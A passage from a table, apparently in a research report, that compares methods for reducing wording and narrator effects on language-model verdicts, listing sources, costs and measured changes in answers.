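| Standard wording for probabilities | *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | One rewriting step | 6.7% of answers change, down from 34.2% |
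| Neutral rewriting of a whole document | No direct test of verdicts | A rewrite, a second verdict and checks for lost evidence | Unknown |
| Third-person rewriting | Wang and colleagues: opinions about exam questions | One rewriting step | Selection and emphasis stay the same |
| Opposite wording | Lim and colleagues: short questions about stereotypes | Four model calls | 8% of the original gap |
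| Averaging over orders | Frohmann and colleagues: document scoring | One run per order | Narrator's effect stays the same |
| Labelling statements | Al Kalbani and colleagues: no comparison without labels | Longer output and checking | Not measured |
| Reasoning first | *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* and Ge and colleagues | Longer processing | From very little to about a third of answers |
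| Training for consistency | Frohmann and colleagues: document order only | A training run | 12.5% of answers change with order; unknown for narrators |
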